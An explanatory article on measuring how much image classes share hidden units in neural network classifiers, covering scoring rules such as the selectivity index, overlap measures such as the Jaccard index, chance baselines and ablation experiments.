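# Class-selective and shared neurons in image classifiers: measuring overlap between classes and testing it by ablation

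## What it means for classes to share units

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled images. A trained network contains thousands of internal elements, called units. Each class might have its own group of units, or many classes might use the same ones. Inter-class entanglement is the degree to which the groups for different classes overlap. Researchers estimate it by recording which units respond most to each class, then test the estimate by switching those units off and checking which classes the network gets wrong.

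### Layers, units and activations

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a non-linear function to each sum. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a fully connected layer, each sum belongs to one neuron, and its value for a given image is the neuron's activation. The last layer has one output per class, and the class with the largest output becomes the label. Each class therefore has its own output unit, so the question of whether classes share units concerns the hidden layers before the last.

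Hidden units respond to different features at different depths. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe units that respond to edge-like patterns in early layers, textures in middle layers and object-like images in the final layers. An edge detector is useful for almost any class, so a measurement of how much classes share units applies only to the layer where it was made.

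In a convolutional layer, a unit is a whole channel. The layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of activations is a channel, or feature map. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write $a_u(x,p)$ for the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ of image $x$. Because every position uses the same weights, a channel detects the same pattern wherever it appears. A cat's ear in the top left corner and one in the bottom right activate different entries of the same channel, and these entries are grouped into one unit because the label "cat" does not depend on where the ear is. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, average over the whole feature map when they measure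 a channel and set the whole map to zero when they remove it.

Counting one unit per filter, instead of one per filter at each position, reduces the count by an order of magnitude. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers with three convolutional layers of 64 filters each, followed by two fully connected layers of 512 neurons each. Each network has 17,280 units before the output if every position is counted separately, and 1,216 if each filter is counted once. Averaging a filter's responses across positions loses information, because a filter that responds strongly at one position can have the same average as one that responds faintly everywhere.

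Vision transformers have a different layout, which comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The network cuts the image into square patches (a 224-by-224 image in 16-by-16 patches gives 196) and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, and reads the label from that token's final state. In each layer, attention moves information between patches, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each patch vector separately, using the same weights for all of them. The MLP expands the vector with a matrix, $W_{in}$, applies a non-linear function to every entry, and brings the result back to the original size with a second matrix, $W_{out}$.

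*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) defines MLP neurons as the entries between the MLP's two matrices, after the non-linear function. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the original ViT paper, has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons each, or 36,864 in all. An MLP neuron has one activation per patch, just as a channel has one per position, and averaging over patches again gives a single number per image.

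A unit's class mean activation is its average activation over all images of a class. A class-selective unit responds much more to one class than to the others.

### The image collections

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes of 600 images each, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "aquatic mammals", for example, contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. The 2012 version of ImageNet, which Dosovitskiy's group used, has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recounts the yearly contest that used ImageNet.

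The superclasses are useful for studying overlap because they already group classes that should be related. These groups follow human categories, though, which may not match what looks alike in a small photograph. Krizhevsky concedes that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables. The bus and the streetcar are also in separate superclasses, "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2".

### Two pictures of a classifier

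One view is that each class has its own group of hidden units. An example is the "cat neuron", which Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, describe as a neuron active only for images of cats. The opposing view is that all classes use the same hidden units, and images of cats and dogs differ in the pattern of activity they produce across those units, much as different words are spelled with the same letters.

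The two views lead to different expectations. Suppose a researcher uses a fixed rule to pick the units that belong to each class, called its class set. If each class has a private group of units, the class sets for cat and dog have few units in common, and their Jaccard index (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either) is close to zero. Removing the cat set ruins the network's recognition of cats but does not affect its recognition of dogs and trucks. Such a network would be modular, meaning that its parts do different jobs and can be removed or kept independently.

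If classes use common units, many units appear in two or more class sets, and classes that look alike should share the most. Removing the cat set would then also hurt the classification of dogs, and perhaps slightly that of trucks. But if the network spreads each class over very many units with plenty of duplication, removing a small set may not hurt any class much.

Counting alone rules out private groups in some networks. If a layer has $M$ units and each of $C$ classes needs $k$ of them, private groups require $Ck \le M$. This limit doesn't apply when classes can share units. Ten units, for example, form only five pairs that don't overlap, but 45 pairs in total. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) makes the argument for visual concepts, since a scene usually contains far more kinds of concept than a layer has channels. The network that Bau's group studied sorts photographs into 365 kinds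 of scene and has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. Their experiments used the 20 most important units for each class. Private sets of that size would take 7,300 units, so the average channel must belong to the sets of about 14 classes. For CIFAR-10, ten sets of 20 would take only 200 of 512 channels, so counting can't rule out private groups and the overlap has to be measured.

Fong and Vedaldi also trained small classifiers on the channels of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to tell whether an image contained a concept such as "dog" or "wheel". In the last convolutional layer, a weighted combination of all channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 88% of concepts. Accuracy stopped improving at around 50 channels for most categories of concept, and at around 15 for scenes. One channel in that layer responded to the torsos of grazing animals and helped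 to identify sheep, cows and horses. This channel can be understood as detecting a body part that the three classes share. Other shared units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no evident connection.

The experiment on the scene network shows how both pictures can be partly right. Bau and colleagues removed single channels and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance is 50%. The four channels whose removal did the most damage detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four together lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes, where chance is 0.27%, fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

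The small overall drop is weaker evidence than it seems that these units serve only ski resorts. If the test images are spread evenly over the classes, losing ski resorts completely can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. The drop was 0.7 points, so more than half of it came from other scenes, as one would expect of units for snow and trees. The authors conclude that each unit matters to a particular set of classes. A class can therefore depend heavily on a few units that other classes also use.

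### The usual study in four steps

Most studies of whether classes share units follow the same steps. The researcher scores every unit for every class, takes each class's top-scoring units as its class set, and compares the sets of different classes. The researcher then ablates each set and retests the network on all classes. Ablating a unit means cancelling its contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. A damage table lists how much each class's accuracy falls when each set is removed.

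Pochinkov and colleagues carried out all four steps on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, using the 20 superclasses as their classes. They scored each MLP neuron by comparing its average activity on the whole dataset with its average activity on one superclass. They then adjusted the size of each superclass's set until removing it reduced accuracy on that superclass by a chosen amount, so the removal step also helped to define the sets. The resulting sets held 12.5% of the neurons on average. Twenty sets of that size add up to 250% of the neurons, so some sharing was unavoidable regardless of what the network had learned.

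The pattern of sharing is more informative than the amount. The sets for insects and for non-insect invertebrates appeared to overlap heavily, and accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to fall together. Removing the set for class A could also hurt class B more than removing B's set hurt A. A Jaccard index is the same in both directions and does not capture this asymmetry, which is one reason to build the damage table even when the overlaps are known. Removals became much less selective when the target was an 80% loss instead of 50%. The suspected cause was the attention layers, which were left intact and may carry enough information about a class to keep it recognisable until many neurons are gone.

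Each step involves choices that can change the answer. In the small networks that Meyes and colleagues studied, different classes of clothing activated different clusters of units, with some regions in common. But the units most selective for a class were not always the ones most active for it, so scoring units by activity and scoring them by selectivity can produce different class sets for the same network.

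### Why the answer matters

Morcos and Barrett cite explaining decisions as a main reason for studying how networks function. If each class had its own group of units, an explanation could be as short as "the network answered 'ski resort' because the ski-resort units were active." When classes share units, the explanation has to include a combination, such as snow with mountains and houses, and account for why the same snow did not lead to another wintry label. This takes more work, but the reader may learn more from it.

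A second use is in removing a class, since a developer may want a classifier to lose one class and keep the rest. Pochinkov's group frame their experiment this way, with a superclass to "forget" and the remaining data to retain. Deleting units that only that class uses would remove it without harming the others. But if fish and aquatic mammals share many units, deleting the fish units also makes the network misclassify some dolphins it used to recognize, and the developer needs to know how many before choosing this method over retraining.

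The same knowledge helps locate faults. Bau's group examined adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an image that make a network give the wrong label, and found that they can be understood as attacks on the units most important to a class. But faults are harder to locate when classes share units. Meyes's group removed units from the first convolutional layer of a network that reads handwritten Japanese characters. One class lost 30.9 percentage points of accuracy and another lost 0.4. Someone who saw only the errors might look for a defect in units specific to the first class, even though the damage was in a layer that processes images of every class.

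### Other meanings of "entanglement"

The word has at least two other uses in neighbouring research, and results about one do not carry over to another.

The more common use concerns images rather than units. Each image produces a list of activations in a layer, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The images of a class form a cloud of points, and the classes are entangled when their clouds mix. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measure the mixing over a batch of $b$ images with points $x_i$ and class labels $y_i$:

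$$l = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; y_j=y_i} e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

The fraction is the probability of drawing a neighbour of the same class when nearer points are more likely to be drawn, and the temperature $T$ sets how much distant points count. A high value of $l$ means the classes are thoroughly mixed. In the last block of a residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) trained on CIFAR-10, mixing fell at first and then rose in every layer except the final one, where it kept falling. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that the earlier layers were finding features that several classes share. This plausibly links mixing to shared units, but the loss measures distances between images and does not identify any unit.

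The number of units two classes share doesn't determine how much their activations overlap. Suppose cats produce activations close to 10 and 6 on two units, dogs produce activations close to 6 and 10, and every other class stays near zero on both. Any sensible rule would assign both units to both classes, yet the cat and dog activations don't overlap. Now suppose instead that cats average slightly higher on one unit and dogs on the other, while individual images vary widely. A rule that takes the top unit for each class would find no shared units, even though the activations overlap heavily.

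The point-cloud sense is still used. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, applies it to cats and dogs in a CIFAR-10 network. A statistical test could not distinguish the two clouds from randomly relabelled ones in the early stages, and first detected separation at the second of three main stages. Majhi also warns that "disentanglement" has another sense in work on generative models, where it means that each coordinate of a representation tracks one independent factor of variation in the data.

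The other use concerns single neurons in language models. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) collect one neuron's outputs over many pieces of text, rescale them to mean zero and variance one, and compute how far their distribution is from a bell curve. They call a neuron highly entangled if this distance is large, and such neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. The calculation doesn't involve image classes or compare sets of neurons.

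## Choosing the units that belong to a class

A class set depends on a scoring rule, which gives every unit a number for every class, and on a cut-off that turns those numbers into a list. The common rules give different results, and three of them sometimes match the same unit with three different classes. The table illustrates this with an invented network of eight units and three classes. It lists each unit's mean activation for each class, then its scores under two of the rules explained below.

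| Unit | Cat mean | Dog mean | Truck mean | Cat difference | Dog difference | Truck difference | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.03 |
| u2 | 8 | 8 | 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| u3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 0.33 |
| u4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | −4.5 | 0.33 |
| u5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| u6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| u7 | 1 | 1 | 6 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 0.71 |
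| u8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 1 |

### Ranking by activity

Let $m_{u,c}$ be the mean activation of unit $u$ over the images of class $c$. The simplest way to choose units for class $c$ is to rank all units by $m_{u,c}$ and keep the highest. With three units per class, the cat set is {u1, u2, u3}, the dog set is {u1, u2, u4} and the truck set is {u1, u2, u7}.

This rule selects the units that are most active on cat images. It ignores their responses to other classes, so u1 and u2, which respond almost equally to every class, enter all three sets. In a real network, such a unit might respond to contrast, or have a large constant term that keeps it active whatever the image. Counting it as shared would suggest that cats and trucks have something in common, when the unit hardly distinguishes between them. The rule also leaves u5 out of the cat set, although u5 responds only to cats.

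Subtracting the average of the other classes removes most of this problem. With $C$ classes, the difference score is

$$d_{u,c} = m_{u,c} - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq c} m_{u,k}$$

For cats, this score is 9 − 8.5 = 0.5 for u1 and 4 − 0 = 4 for u5. The top three units are now {u5, u3, u4} for cat, {u6, u4, u3} for dog and {u7, u8, u2} for truck. Of the two units that respond to every class, only u2 is still selected. It enters the truck set with a score of just 1 because the rule selects three units for each class.

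A difference still depends on the scale of a unit's activations. A unit that ranges from 0 to 100 and only slightly prefers one class can score higher than a unit that ranges from 0 to 1 and responds to a single class. The score also depends on which other classes are in the dataset. For cats, u3 scores 3 because trucks lower the average of the other classes. Without trucks it would score 6 − 5 = 1, although the unit itself would be the same.

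### Ratios and the selectivity index

Dividing instead of subtracting removes the scale. The ratio rule compares a unit's mean absolute activation on the class with its mean absolute activation on a reference set, such as the whole dataset:

$$r_{u,c} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in c}\,|a_u(x)|}{\epsilon + \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{ref}}\,|a_u(x)|}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and absolute values are useful where activations can be negative, as in many transformers. The vision transformer study by Pochinkov and colleagues uses this kind of rule, but its printed formula has the reference set in the numerator and the class in the denominator. As written, it would select neurons that are less active on the class than elsewhere. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes the selected neurons as relevant to the class.

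The most widely discussed score is the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience:

$$SI_u = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's largest class mean and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean over the remaining classes. If no activation is negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean on every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. An index of 0.33 means that the largest class mean is twice the mean over the other classes, and an index of 0.5 means that it is three times as large.

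The index measures how exclusively a unit responds to a class, regardless of how strongly it responds. Unit u8 has a mean of 3 on trucks and zero on everything else, so its index is (3 − 0)/(3 + 0) = 1. It would still be 1 if the truck mean were 0.003. Unit u7 is twice as active on trucks, but its weak response to cats and dogs lowers its index to 5/7, or 0.71. Unit u7 therefore ranks first for trucks under the difference rule, while u8 ranks first under the index.

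For non-negative activations, the ratio rule and the index rank units in the same order. If $q$ is the class mean divided by the mean of the other classes, the index equals $(q-1)/(q+1)$, which increases with $q$. The ratio of the class mean to the whole-dataset mean also increases with $q$ when classes are the same size. Keeping the same number of units per class therefore gives the same sets under either rule, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

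The original index gives each unit one number, for the class that activates it most on average. If a researcher then assigns each unit only to that class, no unit can be in two sets (barring ties), so the overlap is zero by construction. Computing the index separately for each class, with that class's mean in place of $\mu_{max}$, avoids this problem. In the invented network, the per-class index gives the same three-unit sets as the difference rule.

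Morcos et al. acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information and found similar results. Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class.

A unit can also identify a class by being inactive for it. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) describes a unit in a small clothing classifier that was fully active for nine classes and completely inactive for the tenth. Its output separates the tenth class perfectly, yet its selectivity index is only 0.07, and a rule that selects units by high activity would include it in the sets for the other nine classes but not in the set for the tenth.

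### How often a unit fires

A unit's mean activation over a class does not show how its activity is spread across the images. A mean of 4 can come from an activation of 4 on every cat image, or from 40 on one in ten and 0 on the rest. The share of the class's images on which the unit fires, meaning its output is positive, distinguishes these cases.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses this share to describe the pattern of activity typical of a class, in order to prove that inputs with the same pattern will not be misclassified. A unit joins the class's active set if it fires on at least a share $\delta$ of the training images, and its inactive set if it fires on at most $1-\delta$ of them. The pattern therefore also includes silent units like Martin's.

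A lower cut-off $\delta$ admits more units to a class's pattern, so fewer images match all of them. Geng's group counted the complete matches among the test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With $\delta = 1$, 967 of the 980 zeros matched the pattern for zero, as did 20 images of other digits. With $\delta = 0.99$ the numbers fell to 775 and 1, and with $\delta = 0.9$ to 111 and none.

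Firing share, the fraction of a class's images on which a unit fires, ignores how strongly the unit responds, and it doesn't compare classes unless the researcher adds that step. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured a channel that an earlier study had labelled a bus detector. It fired on 99% of bus images, but also on 49% of the others. Its mean activation was 157.6 on buses and 15.2 elsewhere, so most of the difference was in how strongly it fired. If a class's set includes every unit that fires on at least half of its images, this channel could be in the sets of many classes.

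### Attribution scores and large weights

All the rules so far measure what excites a unit and leave out what the network does with its output. An attribution score estimates how much the unit contributed to the network's output for a class. One common form multiplies the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the class's output $z_c$ changes as the unit's activation changes, and averages over the $n_c$ images of the class:

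$$A_{u,c} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x \in c} a_u(x)\,\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial a_u(x)}$$

If the unit is in the last hidden layer and the output layer only takes weighted sums, the gradient is the weight from the unit to the class. Suppose the weight to the cat output is 0.1 for u1 and 1 for u5. On an average cat, u1 contributes 0.9 and u5 contributes 4, although u1 is more than twice as active.

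This score can still be high for a unit that has no effect on the label. If u1 had a weight of 0.5 to all three outputs, it would add 4.5 to each of the cat, dog and truck outputs on an average cat image. The label depends on which output is largest, so it would stay the same. Scoring the unit's effect on the gap between outputs avoids this problem. In earlier layers, the score can also mislead because the gradient describes the effect of a small change in activation, while ablation makes a large one. Martin says that a unit's outgoing weights determine its contribution in principle, but that networks are too complex for this analysis to be practical, so researchers usually remove units and measure what happens.

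A faster method would be to look for large weights, which requires no images. Pruning methods, which shrink networks by deleting parts of them, often delete small weights on the assumption that they are expendable. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, so its ablation cuts one connection and leaves the rest of the unit in place.

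Chen's group ranked the weights by absolute size, then by how much accuracy fell when each was set to zero alone. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two rankings shared slightly over 25% of their weights. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so size is related to importance but is a poor guide to which individual weights matter. The true agreement could be higher, because removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by barely more than noise, and a noisy ranking pushes the overlap towards 10%. The group considers the test most reliable on the smallest of its networks.

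Taken together, the largest weights matter much more. Adding a constant to the top 10% of weights in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random 10%. When the group deleted the top 10% and retrained the remaining weights, the residual networks' accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of random guessing. The lasting damage came mainly from deleting a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights, and the networks recovered almost fully when other parts of the top 10% were deleted. The group cautions that deleting so many large weights may leave the network with too little capacity, and it reports no estimates of variation between runs. All these tests measure accuracy over every class, so even if a weight proved important, they would not show which class it belongs to.

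### Where selectivity scores mislead

*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) compared several selectivity measures on AlexNet, and the 2020 paper extended the comparison. One measure, precision, is the share of a unit's most activating images (usually the top 60) that come from a single class. Martin, who worked on both papers, ran a similar comparison on 9,547 units in small networks.

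One AlexNet unit appears to detect monarch butterflies, with a precision of 0.98 and a selectivity index of 0.92. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are monarchs, but they are only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the analysis. The other monarchs produce activations all the way down the range, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all.

Gale and colleagues also measured the unit's maximum informedness, which is the share of monarch images above a threshold minus the share of other images above it, at the threshold where this difference is largest. The unit scored 0.82, yet by their count more than 99% of the images above that threshold did not show a monarch.

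That last figure is weaker evidence against the unit than it seems, because monarchs make up only about 0.17% of the images. If a threshold let through every monarch and only a tenth of the other images, 98% of the images it let through would still be false alarms. The unit could not serve as a butterfly detector by itself, but it may still be a sensible member of the monarch class set. Units in that set only have to respond more to monarchs than to other classes, and the network can combine many of them.

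High scores can also come from a handful of images. In a network that Martin trained on handwritten digits, one unit responded to a single image, a "1". Its selectivity index and precision were both 1, because it had no activity for any other class. Its maximum informedness was less than 0.01, because it was silent for nearly all the "1"s. This unit is an extreme case, but a fifth of the units in Martin's networks were silent for over 90% of inputs. The selectivity index can also be low for a unit that separates a class perfectly. Gale's group constructed data in which a unit is very active for all classes but always slightly more active for one, and its index is 0.06.

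A unit's preferred class can depend on which score is used. One AlexNet unit's highest selectivity indices are 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the images that activate it most is "orangutan", at 14%. Such a small gap between the top two indices is typical of that layer, where the average was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best.

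One unit can appear selective for many classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and a unit's mean activation is 10 on fifty of them and zero on the rest. For each of the fifty, the other classes average about 0.49, which gives an index of 0.91. A unit that responds equally to two of CIFAR-10's ten classes and not to the others scores only 0.80. Many classes may therefore share a unit that has a high index on ImageNet, and a cut-off chosen on one dataset does not transfer to another.

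Martin concludes that maximum informedness is the most reliable of the measures he compared, because it accounts for both the images that activate a unit and those that don't. However, any unit that completely separates a class from the others scores 1, whether the margin is narrow or wide. Like every score based on activations alone, it also doesn't measure how later layers use the unit.

### From a feature map to one number

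Before any of these rules can score a convolutional channel, the researcher has to reduce its map to a single activation per image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, average over the map after the non-linearity. Taking the maximum instead can reverse the ranking of two channels. Suppose one channel has an activation of 49 at one position of a 7-by-7 map and zero elsewhere, while another has 2 at every position. The first has the lower average (1 against 2) but the higher maximum (49 against 2). Averaging favours channels that respond to textures and backgrounds that fill the picture, while the maximum favours those that respond to small, distinctive details but can let one stray position determine the score.

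Measuring activations before the non-linearity also changes the numbers. A channel with +5 at half its positions and −5 at the other half averages zero before ReLU and 2.5 after it, and later layers receive only the values after ReLU. Negative values can also push the selectivity index above its intended maximum of 1. For example, a class mean of 2 and an average of −1.9 for the other classes give 3.9/0.1, or 39.

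The units chosen for a class also depend on which images are used. Gale's group kept only the images that AlexNet classified correctly, 721,536 out of about 1.3 million, and Martin did the same because he wanted the activity that supports correct answers. Leavitt and Morcos used the whole test set. Dropping the errors removes the dogs that the network mistook for cats, which probably include some of the dog images that activated cat units most, so the classes can look more separate than they are in ordinary use. However, keeping the errors mixes in activity that led to a different label. Computing each class's set of units both ways would show how much the sets depend on this choice.

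### Deciding where to stop

Taking a fixed number of units per class makes the sets easy to compare, but it can include units that barely qualify, such as u2 in the truck set. A threshold excludes such units and lets the sets differ in size. In the invented network, requiring a difference score of at least 2 gives {u5, u3} for cat, {u6, u4} for dog and {u7, u8} for truck, with no shared units. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 puts u3 and u4 in both the cat and dog sets.

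Researchers rarely have a principled reason for the cut-off they choose. Martin points out that one research group set the minimum score for a "localist" unit (one dedicated to a single item) at 0.5 in one paper, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third. When he plotted his own units' scores, he found no gap separating selective units from unselective ones. A claim about sharing is safer if it holds across a range of cut-offs.

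The researcher also has to decide whether to rank units within each layer or across the whole network. Ranking across the network by raw means or differences favours layers with large activations. The index avoids that problem, but it tends to rise with depth. In Martin's four-layer networks, it averaged 0.76 in the first layer and 0.89 in the last. A network-wide ranking by the index would then select more units from later layers, and class sets could look distinct partly because they leave out early units shared by many classes. Ranking within each layer prevents this, but it also selects units from layers where no unit is very selective. Pochinkov's group selected neurons across layers in their main analysis. They took an equal share from each layer only when they compared the selected neurons with clusters, which they had formed within single layers.

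The cut-off can also be set by its effect, as Pochinkov's group did when they sized each set to cause a chosen drop in accuracy. Every set then has a comparable effect on its own class, which helps when measuring how much removing it reduces accuracy on the other classes. But the damage to the target class is no longer evidence that the scoring rule found the right neurons, since the researcher kept adding neurons until the damage appeared. Set sizes, which had a spread of 6 percentage points in that study, also depend on how robust each class is. A class that needs more neurons removed will have a larger set, which overlaps more with the others even if its members are chosen at random.

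## Computing overlap and comparing it with chance

Once every class has a set of units, measuring overlap starts with counting. Write $|A|$ for the number of units in class set $A$ and $|A \cap B|$ for the number in both $A$ and $B$. There are three common ways to turn the shared count into a proportion:

$$f(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad O(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

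The one-sided fraction $f$ is the share of $A$'s units that also belong to $B$. $J$ is the Jaccard index. The overlap coefficient $O$ is the number of shared units divided by the size of the smaller set, so it equals 1 whenever the larger set contains the smaller one.

If both sets have $k$ units, the three measures carry the same information, because $f$ and $O$ are equal and $J = f/(2-f)$. Jaccard values are generally lower. Two sets that share half their units have a Jaccard index of one third, and two sets that share two thirds have an index of 0.5.

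The measures can give very different values when the sets differ in size. Suppose $A$ has 100 units, $B$ has 400, and they share 80. Then 80% of $A$ lies in $B$, but only 20% of $B$ lies in $A$. The overlap coefficient is 0.8 and the Jaccard index is 80/420, or 0.19. Even if $B$ contained all of $A$, the Jaccard index would be only 0.25, so a low value can result from one class having a much larger set.

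Pochinkov and colleagues used the one-sided fraction, although their class sets ranged from 6.5% to 18.5% of the neurons. If the smallest and largest sets were independent, about 18.5% of the smallest would still fall in the largest, and about 6.5% of the largest would fall in the smallest. A table of one-sided fractions is therefore asymmetric even for random sets of different sizes.

In the invented network of eight units, ranking by raw activity makes every pair of classes share two of the four units selected for at least one of them, a Jaccard index of 0.5. Cat therefore overlaps with truck as much as with dog. Under the difference rule, cat and dog still score 0.5, but truck shares no units with either.

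### Comparing all the scores at once

A cut-off throws away most of the scores, and units just above and just below it may hardly differ. An alternative is to compare the full list of scores for one class with the full list for another. The cosine similarity of classes $a$ and $b$, with scores $s_{u,a}$ and $s_{u,b}$ for unit $u$, is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_u s_{u,a}\,s_{u,b}}{\sqrt{\sum_u s_{u,a}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u s_{u,b}^2}}$$

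The correlation is the same calculation, done after subtracting each class's average score over all units from its scores. The table gives both for the eight-unit network, where the dog and truck pair has the same values as the cat and truck pair.

| Measure | Cat and dog | Cat and truck |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, raw activity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cosine, raw activity | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Correlation, raw activity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
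| Jaccard index, difference scores | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cosine, difference scores | 0.05 | −0.72 |
| Correlation, difference scores | 0.03 | −0.72 |

The raw cosines are high for both pairs, partly because activations after ReLU are never negative and partly because u1 and u2 respond to every class. Correlation subtracts the average over units, but u1 and u2 are well above that average for every class, so cat and truck still correlate at 0.50.

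Cat and dog share two of their three top units, but the correlation between their difference scores is only 0.03. The private units u5 and u6 lower the correlation, but it is still above chance, because the expected value with three unrelated classes is −0.5, as explained below.

Unlike set measures, full-list measures count agreement on every unit, including those that neither class uses. A few units with very large scores can dominate a full-list measure, and replacing scores with ranks reduces their influence. It's sensible to compute both kinds of measure and look into any disagreement between them.

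### The overlap that chance produces

Two classes can share units by luck, and large sets share more of them. To work out how many, fix set $A$ and draw the units of $B$ at random from the $n$ units in the layer. Each unit of $B$ has a probability of $|A|/n$ of landing in $A$, so the expected number of shared units is

$$E\,|A\cap B| = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{n}$$

which is $k^2/n$ when both sets have $k$ units. Dividing by $|A|$ gives the expected one-sided fraction, $|B|/n$. It depends only on the size of the other set.

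Take a layer of 512 channels and class sets of 51, or about a tenth of the layer. The expected number of shared units is 51²/512, or 5.1, and the corresponding Jaccard index is 5.1/(102 − 5.1), or about 0.05. The count follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and its variance for equal sets is

$$\operatorname{Var}|A\cap B| = k\cdot\frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\frac{n-k}{n-1}$$

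The standard deviation here is about 2.0, so sharing seven units would be unremarkable, but sharing twenty would be far more than random sets produce.

The Jaccard index expected by chance rises quickly with set size. It is 0.2 for two random sets that each hold a third of the units, and 0.54 for two that each hold 70%. An index of 0.5 can therefore be strong evidence of sharing between small sets but slightly below chance for large ones.

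### When the simple baseline is too low

The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a class set. In real networks some units are much more likely to be chosen than others, whatever the class, and this raises the overlap between classes that have nothing in common.

Units that respond strongly to all images have the most obvious effect on overlap. Suppose that 20 of the 512 channels are in every class set for this reason, and each class draws its other 31 units at random from the remaining 492. The expected number of shared units is then 20 + 31²/492, or about 22, and the Jaccard index is about 0.27. Compared with a baseline of 0.05, this would make any two classes look strongly related.

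Difference scores remove a constant response but still favour channels whose activations vary widely. If all the top units came from the same 128 of these channels, two random sets of 51 would share about 20 units. Units that never fire have a similar effect, because they are counted in $n$ but no class will ever select them.

Layers cause the same problem on a larger scale. In ViT-Base, two random sets that each hold 12.5% of the MLP neurons share 12.5% of their members. But a network-wide ranking may favour certain layers. If it took both sets entirely from the last three of the twelve layers, two unrelated classes would share 50%. The remedy is to calculate chance layer by layer. With $a_l$ and $b_l$ units from layer $l$, which has $n_l$ units in total, the expected number of shared units is

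$$\sum_l \frac{a_l\,b_l}{n_l}$$

When the two classes spread their units over the layers in the same proportions, the layer-by-layer baseline is at least as high as the simple one, and the two are equal only if those proportions match the layer sizes. A researcher can go further by sorting each layer's units into groups with similar overall activity and variability, then drawing random sets with the same number from each group as the real sets. Any overlap beyond that baseline can't come from depth, general activity or scale. Matching on too many properties could hide real sharing, though, since a unit may be highly active overall because many classes use it.

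### Overlap fixed by the scoring rule

Some scoring rules partly determine the overlap, whatever the network has learned. For instance, assigning each unit only to its highest-scoring class makes every overlap zero. The same would happen in a network with random weights, so the zeros aren't evidence that classes have private groups of units.

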